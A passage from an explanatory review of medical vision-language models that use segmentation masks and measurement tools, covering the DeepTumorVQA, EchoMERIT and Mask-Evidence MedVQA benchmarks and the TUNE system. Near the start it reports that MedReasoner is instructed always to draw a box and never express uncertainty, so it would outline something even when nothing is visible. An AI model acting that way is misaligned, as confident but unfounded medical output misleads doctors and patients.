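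If the VLM mistakenly chooses the heart, the answer will be wrong even if every later step succeeds. A unified model can make the same mistake. MedPixel's masks averaged 87 Dice when its explanation named the right target and 42 when it didn't. Its reply contains an explanation and a mask, but no box to check.

Some causes of breathlessness, such as asthma, may leave nothing to see on an X-ray. MedReasoner is instructed to give a box every time and never to express uncertainty in its reasoning, so it would outline something anyway. Even a perfect mask of the pneumonia wouldn't prove that the pneumonia was causing the breathlessness, so the doctor would still need the patient's history and other tests.

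## Measuring organs and tumours in CT, in the DeepTumorVQA benchmark

Some diagnoses depend more on an organ's size or density, which software can compute from a mask, than on its location. For example, a spleen above a certain volume counts as enlarged, and a liver that absorbs unusually few X-rays probably contains fat. *DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well VLMs answer such questions about abdominal CT scans, and how much it helps to let tools do the measuring.

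The collection has 9,262 scans from 17 public datasets. A team of 23 radiologists outlined the organs and 11,319 lesions in them. Ordinary code computes volumes, densities and lesion counts from these masks, and a fixed program for each of 42 kinds of question turns the numbers into an answer. The test has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about 991 scans from patients who are not in the training set. The questions belong to four stages, each building on the earlier ones.

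| Stage | Kinds of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 9 | Is there a lesion in the liver? |
| Measurement | 5 | What is the volume of the right kidney? |
| Visual reasoning | 16 | Which kidney is larger? |
| Medical reasoning | 12 | Does this patient have fatty liver? |

Recognition questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%. Measurement questions offer four numbers, so guessing scores 25%.

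### A fatty-liver question, step by step

An agent may take up to eight steps. One tool reports whether a mask exists for a named organ or lesion, and where it is. Another returns a volume, average density, diameter or count. A third looks up diagnostic criteria, and a fourth returns cropped slices of an organ. The expected sequence of steps for fatty liver is short.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
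| 1 | Look up "fatty liver" | Criterion: liver density divided by spleen density is below 1.0 |
| 2 | Measure the liver's average density | 42.1 Hounsfield units |
| 3 | Measure the spleen's average density | 119.8 Hounsfield units |
| 4 | Compare | 42.1 / 119.8 = 0.35, so the answer is yes |

Chen and colleagues ran agents under three conditions. With oracle tools, the two densities come from the radiologists' masks. With automatic tools, they come from masks produced by TotalSegmentator, a model that outlines a fixed list of organs in CT scans and, unlike MedSAM, does not need a box as input. In the third condition, the agent gets only crops and the criteria, so it has to judge density from the shades of grey in the crops.

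An imperfect mask changes the answers to some questions but not others. Suppose the automatic liver mask includes some nearby fat, so that 5% of it measures −100 units. The liver's measured average falls to 0.95 × 42.1 − 0.05 × 100 = 35.0. The ratio is now 0.29, and the answer is still yes. But other questions are about how severe the fatty liver is, and the benchmark's program uses 40 units as the threshold between "light" and "moderate to severe". For those questions, the same error would change the answer from "light" to "moderate to severe".

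### What exact measurements fix

The table gives accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose VLM. Without tools, it receives five slices of the relevant organ. In the last row, it receives the measurements as text, with no image or tools.

| Condition | Overall | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices, no tools | 38.5 | 58.4 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 27.4 |
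| Oracle tools | 48.5 | 50.1 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 52.3 |
| Crops and criteria only | 40.3 | 59.7 | 29.5 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Measurements as text, no image | 54.4 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 59.1 |

Oracle tools more than doubled the model's accuracy on measurement and nearly doubled it on medical reasoning. The model could therefore apply many of the medical criteria but had lacked the measurements to do so. Gemini-3-Flash gained more, with its overall accuracy rising from 38.8% to 61.9%.

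Recognition accuracy fell to chance, although this should have been the easiest stage to fix because a single tool call shows whether a lesion mask exists. On a subset of recognition questions, Qwen3.5-9B mostly chose the right tool but gave it the expected target only 36% of the time. If an agent requests the liver instead of the liver tumour, it gets a correct mask that doesn't answer the question.

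Long chains of tool calls hurt performance on visual reasoning questions. On 17% to 18% of all questions, the agent used up its eight steps, often by segmenting and measuring the same organ again. In one published run, a smaller agent had both numbers it needed by step 4, but it then segmented both organs again, took two irrelevant measurements and never answered.

The last row of the table suggests how much these mistakes lower the score. Qwen3.5-9B did better with a list of numbers than with the image and the tools that produce those numbers, although the comparison is slightly inexact because the oracle score covers only 7,729 of the questions. The effect also depends on the model. Meissa-4B, the smaller agent in that run, scored 33.0% from the same list, below the 38.2% it reached from slices alone.

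Crops raised Qwen3.5-9B's score slightly but lowered Gemini-3-Flash's to 35.3% and Meissa-4B's to 31.5%, both below their scores without tools. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Meissa-4B had to estimate the volume of a right kidney, which was 203.1 cm³. From the ordinary slices, it guessed 170 to 190 cm³. After requesting a crop, it estimated the kidney's length and width by eye, treated the kidney as an ellipsoid and got 105 cm³.

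### Training with tools and without them

The model in *Meissa* (2026) learned to act as a medical agent by imitating about 40,000 runs of Gemini-3-Flash. Chen and colleagues trained it further for DeepTumorVQA, producing two versions. One learned from 20,000 tool traces like the fatty-liver example, and the other learned to answer directly from the slices.

| Meissa-4B | Training examples | Overall | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
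|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, no tools | None | 38.2 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 28.5 |
| No further training, oracle tools | None | 46.0 | 64.4 | 35.2 | 50.7 |
| Trained on traces, oracle tools | 20,000 | 63.8 | 78.3 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Trained on answers, no tools | 428,000 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 65.2 | 64.0 |

The traces almost eliminated the loops, reducing the share of questions on which the agent ran out of steps from 23.2% to 0.3%. But the version without tools still scored higher overall, even though the one with tools had access to perfect measurements.

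It also had 21 times as many examples, from more than 8,000 scans, while the traces came from only 283. Nobody has trained the two approaches on equal data, so the result doesn't establish which is better. The tools account for some of the gap in visual reasoning. They can't report which segment of the liver holds the largest lesion or which organ lies next to it, so Chen and colleagues left four kinds of location question out of the traces.

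The tool-free version's 66.7% on measurement is surprisingly high for a model that receives five slices and can't count voxels. The answer options may help, but they can't be the main explanation, because a version trained to write its answers without any options scored 61.3% overall, with partial credit for close numbers. For most quantities, the question generator picks the three wrong numbers at random within 30% of the right one. The right answer is therefore one of the two middle values about three-quarters of the time, and guessing between those two scores about 37.5% without looking at the scan.

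### With TotalSegmentator's masks

The automatic condition is closest to real use, because hospitals don't have oracle tools. Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.9% in it and kept about half of its gain from oracle tools. The loss came from measurement and visual reasoning. Recognition was almost unchanged at 48.9%, and medical reasoning was higher than with oracle tools, at 61.3%. The agent also needed more steps (7.1 on average, against 4.2), and 18% of its runs ended without a usable answer.

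When Chen and colleagues added random errors of about 10% to the oracle values, accuracy on measurement fell from 64.8% to 39.6%, but accuracy on medical reasoning fell only from 52.3% to 45.5%. Answer options for a volume can be as little as 3% apart, whereas medical grades cover wide ranges, which helps explain the difference. For example, any spleen between 500 and 800 cm³ counts as moderately enlarged.

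Better software around the same model recovers some of the loss. *EXACT* (2026) also tested Qwen3.5-9B on the 10,000 questions, using measurements from TotalSegmentator and no expert masks. Ordinary tool use scored 47.5%. Compiling the answer procedure into steps that a program executes raised the score to 52.2%, while describing the procedure in the prompt added less than one percentage point.

The version of Meissa-4B trained on traces dropped much less than Qwen3.5-9B, from 63.8% to 60.9%. Chen and colleagues calculate that it kept 93% of the gain from oracle tools, but they measure that gain from a chance level of 25%. If the gain is measured from the 38.2% that Meissa-4B scored without tools, the trained version kept 22.7 of 25.6 points, or 89%.

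Even this smaller figure flatters the masks. TotalSegmentator supplied no masks of tumours or cysts, and most kinds of question are about those.

| What the question needs | Kinds of question | Oracle masks | TotalSegmentator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs only | 12 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Organs and lesions | 5 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Lesions only | 25 | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| All questions | 42 | 63.8 | 60.9 |

The first row, where accuracy fell by 6.6 points, is the real test of automatic segmentation. The agent had learned to answer questions about lesions from organ measurements and general medical knowledge when the tool found no mask. This sometimes worked better than using the correct mask. Without the lesion masks, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 66.5% on whether the pancreas contains a lesion, but fell from 78.2% to 61.3% on whether a kidney contains a tumour. A doctor could hardly rely on either answer,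 because the system never located a tumour.

At 60.9%, the agent also scores 5.4 points below the version trained to answer without tools, and newer single models score higher still. *RadSight* (2026) reports 73.4% for RadSight-4B, which was not trained on the benchmark's questions, although some of its training data came from the same source as the benchmark's scans. *A 3D foundation model unifying CT interpretation and segmentation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces HoloCT, a single model that can write an answer and produce 3D masks to go with it. Requesting the masks raised average accuracy across DeepTumorVQA and a second benchmark from 68.0% to 76.0% for the 4B version, and from 75.9% to 77.1% for the 8B version. Producing a mask may therefore improve the answer even when no separate tool takes measurements.

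### Two radiologists on 200 questions

Two radiologists who had not worked on the annotations answered 200 of the questions, with the whole scan available in a viewer. The junior one, with seven years' experience, chose from the options and scored 45.0%. The senior one, with 13 years', wrote answers without seeing the options and scored 54.5% after Chen and colleagues matched each answer to the closest option. The two radiologists answered in different formats and had different levels of experience, and each score has a margin of error of about seven points.

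Both are below the 66.3% of the fine-tuned Meissa-4B, but this is weak evidence that the model reads scans better. The senior radiologist got only 40% of the measurement questions right, because a person estimating a volume by eye can rarely distinguish options a few per cent apart. When answers were written and close numbers earned partial credit, the same radiologist scored 73.7% on measurement and the best model scored 59.8%. Radiologists normally use software when they need an exact volume.

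The junior radiologist's score on recognition, 14 out of 30 on yes-or-no questions, is harder to explain. With so few questions, it may be bad luck, but some of the reference answers may also be debatable.

### An answer key made from masks

The oracle tools and the answer key use the same masks. For a question about liver volume, the tool returns the correct answer, so the oracle condition mainly tests whether an agent can fetch a number and compare it with a threshold. A method that estimates volume another way is scored as wrong whenever it disagrees with the annotators' outline.

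That outline is uncertain. Different annotators' masks of the pancreas had an average Dice of 0.87. If one mask lies entirely inside another, a Dice of 0.87 means that the smaller has 77% of the larger's volume (0.87 / (2 − 0.87)). Two experts' measurements of the same pancreas can therefore differ by more than two answer options do.

The medical rules are simplified too. A liver density of 42.1 units is "light" under the benchmark's rule for fatty liver and "moderate" under its rule for grading steatosis, which is another name for the same condition. Chen and colleagues also publish a sample report with the same liver and spleen densities that calls the case severe. That report describes a scan taken after an injection of contrast dye, which brightens the liver and spleen by different amounts. Doctors normally apply the ratio of the two densities to scans without dye. Chen and colleagues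 state that the rules are for evaluation, not diagnosis. They also limit their finding that measurements are often enough to structured questions like these, which leave out organ texture, tumour margins and changes between scans.

Results in *CT-Navigator* (2026) suggest that DeepTumorVQA's questions favour measurement tools more than other benchmarks' questions do. Adding retrieval and measurement tools to an agent that had only perception tools raised its accuracy on DeepTumorVQA from 43.7% to 53.6%. Its average over all the benchmarks in the comparison rose by only 3.5 points, 1.9 of which came from the measurement tools.

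### Heart ultrasound, in EchoMERIT

*EchoMERIT* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), a system for heart ultrasound, uses a more independent answer key, taken mostly from measurements and reports in hospital records. A typical question requires several measurements from different views of the heart, a formula and a guideline. The agents' tools include two models that each estimate dozens of heart measurements from video, other models that outline the left ventricle, a calculator with 16 formulas and a set of 19 guideline rules.

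On 242 questions about full examinations, four VLMs working directly from the video scored 17.8% to 31.4%, while agents with tools scored 56.6% to 70.7%. The agents led despite stricter scoring, which required them to cite a relevant measurement as well as give the right answer. But the direct VLMs received at most eight frames and had no training on the task, and the weakest did about as well as a language model that received no images (17.4%). DeepTumorVQA's fine-tuned models show how much such training can help, but Liang and colleagues report no comparable models for these questions.

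The agents made mistakes like those in DeepTumorVQA, such as skipping a formula or confusing centimetres with millimetres. EchoMERIT adds written guidance, drawn from training cases, about how each tool behaves and which steps to follow. A program also checks units, formulas and citations, and sends the agent back to correct errors. With Qwen3-8B as the planner, the guidance raised accuracy on answerable questions from 54.8% to 63.8%. The checks didn't raise this accuracy further, but they made the agent refuse all 32 questions that its tools couldn't answer, up from 22, whereas MedReasoner always draws a box instead of refusing.

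EchoMERIT also tries to correct the tools' errors. A small network predicts the error in a tool's estimate from the estimate itself and a map of the pixels that most influenced it. For ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, this reduced the average error from 5.18 to 4.37 percentage points. A version given only the estimate reached 4.68, so more than half of the improvement came without the map. On full examinations, where the tools already combine several views, the correction made almost no difference to the final answers.

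Training the planner on these procedures raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.3%, close to those of much stronger models, but the gain didn't carry over to another benchmark, MIMICEchoQA. The trained planner scored 37.6% there, while the same model with tools but none of EchoMERIT's additions scored 49.0%. Both scores were below the 57.4% that would result from choosing option B every time.

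## Using a correct mask to answer a medical question, in Mask-Evidence MedVQA

In DeepTumorVQA, software turns a mask into a number that an agent can compare with a threshold. Whether a breast lump looks malignant is harder to reduce to a number, so agents usually draw the mask on the scan and give the picture back to the VLM. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, National University of Singapore and Microsoft, November 2026) tests how well VLMs use such a mask when it is correct. In the formula from the first section, p is then 1, so accuracy depends only on r₁.

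A mask should help because it can point the model to the relevant region of the image. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the attention of eight medical VLMs matched the relevant region less well on medical images than on everyday photographs.

### The benchmark

Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to construct Mask-Evidence MedVQA, a set of 2,494 multiple-choice questions, from public datasets with known diagnoses and expert masks.

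| Type of image | Possible answers | Questions | Score for always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | Benign or malignant lesion | 128 | 67.2 |
| Chest X-ray | COVID-19, non-COVID disease or normal | 1,166 | 50.0 |
| Endoscopy | Neoplastic or non-neoplastic polyp | 200 | 72.0 |
| CT | Kidney tumour or cyst | 1,000 | 50.0 |

Huang and colleagues designed the masks not to reveal the answers. Because the X-ray dataset outlines infected areas only in patients with COVID-19, they used masks of the lungs instead. They also removed the colours that distinguished classes in the original masks.

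Three reviewers checked 200 of the questions. They judged whether the image alone was enough to answer, whether the answer matched the original label and whether the mask was relevant. A majority passed 96% of the questions on all three criteria, and all three reviewers passed 90.5%.

### One mask, drawn twelve ways

*Visual Prompt Engineering for Vision Language Models in Radiology* (2024) tried drawing arrows, boxes and circles on scans for VLMs, and *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a VLM on scans with Grounding DINO's detections drawn as scribbles, rectangles or ellipses. Huang and colleagues instead kept the expert mask fixed and changed only how it was drawn. The table shows the change in GPT-5.6's accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an overlay, which covers the masked region with translucent colour.

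| Drawing | Ultrasound | X-ray | Endoscopy | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +0.8 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Cyan outline | +1.6 | +4.3 | −4.0 | +1.7 |
| Filled outline | +1.6 | +2.7 | −3.0 | −1.3 |
| Bounding box | −0.8 | +6.3 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Circle | −1.6 | +8.3 | −6.5 | +0.3 |
| Crosshair at the centre | −3.9 | +7.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Arrow | −3.1 | −2.0 | −5.5 | −2.3 |
| Calipers (marks at the ends of the longest axis) | −0.8 | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
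| Enlarged crop | −4.7 | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Enlarged panel beside the full image | −0.8 | +5.0 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Mask alone | +0.8 | +3.3 | −1.5 | −3.7 |

No way of showing the mask works best for every type of image. Calipers raised accuracy by 14.7 points on X-rays but lowered it by 6.0 on endoscopy, while cropping raised it by 9.7 and lowered it by 7.5. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. One ultrasound question is worth 0.8 points, so the ultrasound results range from two more correct answers to six fewer. The X-ray and CT changes are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests that Huang and colleagues used samples of 300 questions.

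It isn't clear why calipers help so much on X-rays. An overlay tints the lung texture that the VLM needs to examine, which might explain why almost every other drawing did better. But the published answering prompt also includes the original X-ray, and an outline, which leaves the lungs clear too, gained only 6.0 points. The length of a lung is also of little use in identifying COVID-19.

The best drawing may also depend on the VLM. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, varied the markers on everyday photographs and found that this could change accuracy by up to 21% and reorder the model rankings. They found no marker that was best for every model.

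A crop can do more harm when it replaces the full image. In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) cropped scans to correct boxes for 589 questions about anatomy. Accuracy on questions with short, fixed answers fell for all four general-purpose VLMs, by 0.9 to 18.0 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to lost context, such as which side of the body the region is on. They suggest overlays as one alternative, but the X-ray results above show that an overlay isn't always a good substitute.

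### When a correct mask changes the answer

Huang and colleagues also counted how often a mask corrected a wrong answer or caused a harmful flip. They used Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning it on the correct answers to similar questions. The table lists corrections first, then harmful flips, as percentages of all questions. SLAKE is an existing set of radiology questions, and these results cover only the questions about a structure with an expert mask.

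| What the model receives | X-ray | Endoscopy | SLAKE subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mask | 8.1 / 5.7 | 12.5 / 6.0 | 6.1 / 5.5 |
| Predicted mask | 8.7 / 5.7 | 12.0 / 7.0 | 5.0 / 5.4 |
| No mask, but a choice between two of its own answers | 3.8 / 3.3 | 6.5 / 6.0 | 3.8 / 3.6 |

Without a mask, the model answered 60.6% of X-ray questions correctly. Adding the expert mask therefore corrected about 21% of its wrong answers and made about 9% of its right answers wrong. ToolGate found that agents can defer to wrong tool outputs, but here the mask was correct.

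The mask didn't cause all of this harm. The control in the last row shows that some answers change simply because the model answers again. On endoscopy, the expert mask produced no more harmful flips than the control, and on the other two sets it produced about two percentage points more. The mask's benefit is clearer, since it produced more corrections than the control on all three sets.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a highlighted region can lead the model to make false associations. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists arrows, circles and crops centred on a lesion among the shortcuts that can reveal the answer to a medical image question. A model trained on such images might treat any marked region as abnormal. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* recounts an earlier case in which pen marks beside harmless moles led a classifier to rate several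 of them as more suspicious.

### TUNE, applied to a breast lump

Huang and colleagues designed TUNE ("Tool Use is Not Enough") to choose how to draw a mask and whether to accept the resulting answer. Suppose a breast ultrasound shows a dark lump with a jagged edge that partly blends into the surrounding tissue, and the question is whether the lump is benign or malignant.

The edge matters here. Thinyu, Lokeskrawee and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Breast Imaging-Reporting and Data System Classification of Palpable Breast Masses*, studied 390 patients at a Thai hospital. The lump had an irregular shape in 72% of patients whose scans radiologists had rated suspicious, but in only 3 of the 192 with lower ratings. (Shape is one of the things that radiologists use to assign these ratings, so some of this gap is built in.)

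TUNE would handle the lump in four steps:

1. **Choose a target.** The Planner has to name a region that would look different depending on the answer. "Breast" would produce much the same mask either way, whereas "breast lesion" would show the lump's shape. The Planner may not request a "malignant tumour", because that would put one of the possible answers into the request. BiomedParse then produces the mask.
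2. **Choose a drawing.** The Presenter receives the scan, the question and measurements of the mask, and picks one of the 12 drawings before seeing any of them. For this lump, it might choose an outline.
3. **Answer twice.** The VLM answers once from the scan alone and once with the drawing as well. The second prompt tells it to check that the marked region really is a breast lesion and to ignore the drawing if it isn't. Suppose it misses the jagged edge at first and answers "benign", then answers "malignant" when it sees the outline.
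4. **Choose an answer.** Since the answers differ, the Critic compares them, with the scan and the drawing in view. The answers appear in random order, but the prompt says which one used the mask. If the Critic picks "malignant", the mask has corrected the answer.

Suppose the lump is smooth, oval and benign. The VLM might answer correctly from the scan alone, then switch to "malignant" because the outline makes the lump look like something a doctor has flagged. The Critic should keep the first answer, even though the mask is accurate here too.

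One copy of Qwen3.5-9B performs all four roles. Huang and colleagues trained it with LoRA on 18,480 questions from the four benchmark datasets and three public ones, excluding the test questions. The first stage used successful runs on 60% of the questions to teach it which drawings lead to correct answers. The second stage used pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct to teach it to act as the Critic. The Planner received no specific training in choosing targets.

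### How much each part adds

Full TUNE scored 9.1 points higher on average over the seven datasets than direct tool use, in which the original Qwen3.5-9B receives an overlay and its answer is final. This gain therefore includes the effect of fine-tuning on questions from the same datasets. With the same trained weights, TUNE scored 6.2 points higher than the model without masks on all seven datasets, and 4.0 points higher on the three public ones.

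The table separates the parts on four of the datasets. OmniMedVQA is a broad public collection of questions about medical images.

| Version | SLAKE | OmniMedVQA | X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no mask | 75.1 | 81.4 | 58.8 | 72.0 |
| Trained model, no mask | 84.5 | 93.6 | 61.5 | 73.5 |
| Trained model, overlay | 84.0 | 93.2 | 64.1 | 78.0 |
| Trained model, overlay and Critic | 87.0 | 95.9 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
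| Trained model, chosen drawing | 87.6 | 96.4 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Full TUNE | 90.2 | 98.2 | 72.3 | 83.0 |

On SLAKE and OmniMedVQA, training accounted for most of the improvement over the original model, and adding an overlay to the trained model slightly lowered its score. On X-rays and endoscopy, managing the mask mattered much more. The original model scored 72.0% on endoscopy, the same as it would have scored by calling every polyp neoplastic.

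Choosing the drawing helped most on X-rays, but a fixed rule would have achieved much of this gain. Always using calipers scored 70.4%, compared with 71.8% for the Presenter, though Huang and colleagues picked the best fixed drawing using the test answers, which favours the rule. The Presenter also does worse on unfamiliar types of image. When trained only on ultrasound, endoscopy and CT, it scored 65.6% on X-rays, compared with 63.4% for overlays and 70.0% for calipers.

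The Critic added only 0.5 points on X-rays but 4.5 on endoscopy. When exactly one of the two answers was right, it chose correctly about 76% of the time on X-rays and 74% on endoscopy. The published scores imply that always accepting the answer with the mask would have been right in about 73% of these X-ray cases but only 59% of the endoscopy cases, which left the Critic more room to improve accuracy on endoscopy. The Critic also needs training, since a version that was only prompted lowered accuracy on all four image types in the benchmark.

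The Critic seems to benefit from seeing the drawing, though the evidence is limited. On 27 pairs of endoscopy answers, it chose correctly 15 times from the text alone, 17 times when it also saw the original image, and 20 times when the drawing was added.

TUNE changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones than the fine-tuned model with an expert mask, even though TUNE used predicted masks. On the SLAKE subset, TUNE corrected 7.5% of answers and spoiled 2.6%, compared with 6.1% and 5.5% for the fine-tuned model. Some of the difference may come from TUNE's additional training.

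The Critic also protects against bad masks. Over all 2,494 questions, the trained model scored 68.2% without a mask and 64.2% with a deliberately wrong one. Full TUNE scored 68.6% with the wrong masks and 76.5% with its usual predicted ones. Better masks would add little. On 1,564 questions where an expert mask was available for TUNE's chosen target, using it instead of the predicted mask raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.8%.

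### Other models and a rival system

TUNE helped stronger VLMs less. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash with a reduced version of TUNE that had a Planner, a fixed overlay and a separately trained Critic. The table gives average accuracy on the three public datasets.

| Model | No mask | Overlay, answer accepted | Reduced TUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 77.6 |
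| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80.2 | 75.6 | 80.1 |

The overlay lowered both models' scores. The reduced version of TUNE recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the models alone. This comparison omits the Presenter, so a better choice of drawing might still help the models.

*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar system. One VLM proposes what to segment, a medical segmenter outlines it, and a second VLM answers from the scan plus a mask, an enlarged crop or a "global" view that highlights nothing in particular. Du and colleagues trained the answering model on all three views, and it averaged 74.8% with the mask, 74.9% with the crop and 74.0% with the global view. Training on varied views may therefore make a model less sensitive to how the evidence is presented. A version trained without any of these views scored 72.4%, so most of the improvement remained even when the model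 received no useful mask at test time, much as most of the gain from training with a cropping tool remained without the tool.

CARE can also use GPT-5 to choose the view and review the answer. The reviews corrected 4.84% of answers but changed 3.05% from right to wrong. CARE with GPT-5 averaged 83.1% on the three public datasets, compared with 86.3% for TUNE. But TUNE's lead depends on its newer VLM. With InternVL3-8B, which CARE also uses to answer, TUNE scored 82.0%, lower than CARE with GPT-5 but higher than CARE without it (81.0%).

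### How far the results extend

Nearly all the detailed tests of TUNE use Qwen3.5-9B. The questions in Mask-Evidence MedVQA are all multiple choice, with two or three possible diagnoses, so the Planner can look for a region that distinguishes them. Doctors often ask questions without a list of possible answers. TUNE's smallest gain over the trained model without masks was 1.8 points, on VQA-RAD, a public dataset that includes open-ended questions. The Critic was also least accurate on that dataset, choosing correctly in 62.3% of the cases where exactly one answer was right.

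The Critic shares its weights with the model that answers, so it might make the same mistakes. However, using three separate models hardly changed the results, averaging 86.1% compared with 85.9% for the shared model. A larger limitation is that the Critic can only choose between the two answers it receives, and on X-rays both were wrong for 22.4% of questions.

The breast-ultrasound scores may be too high. The images come from BUSI, a public dataset in which more than 40% of images have significant defects, according to *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis*. Some are duplicates, and some already have measurement marks, which could interfere with a test of drawn calipers. BUSI has 647 images of lesions, according to *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification*, and Huang and colleagues used 645, so they can't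 have removed many duplicates. They report splitting by patient only for the CT data. *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound* (2026) found that when BUSI images are split at random, about a third of the test images have a duplicate or another image of the same patient in the training set. This overlap could inflate TUNE's 89.8% on ultrasound, but it wouldn't affect the comparison of drawings, because Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-5.6.
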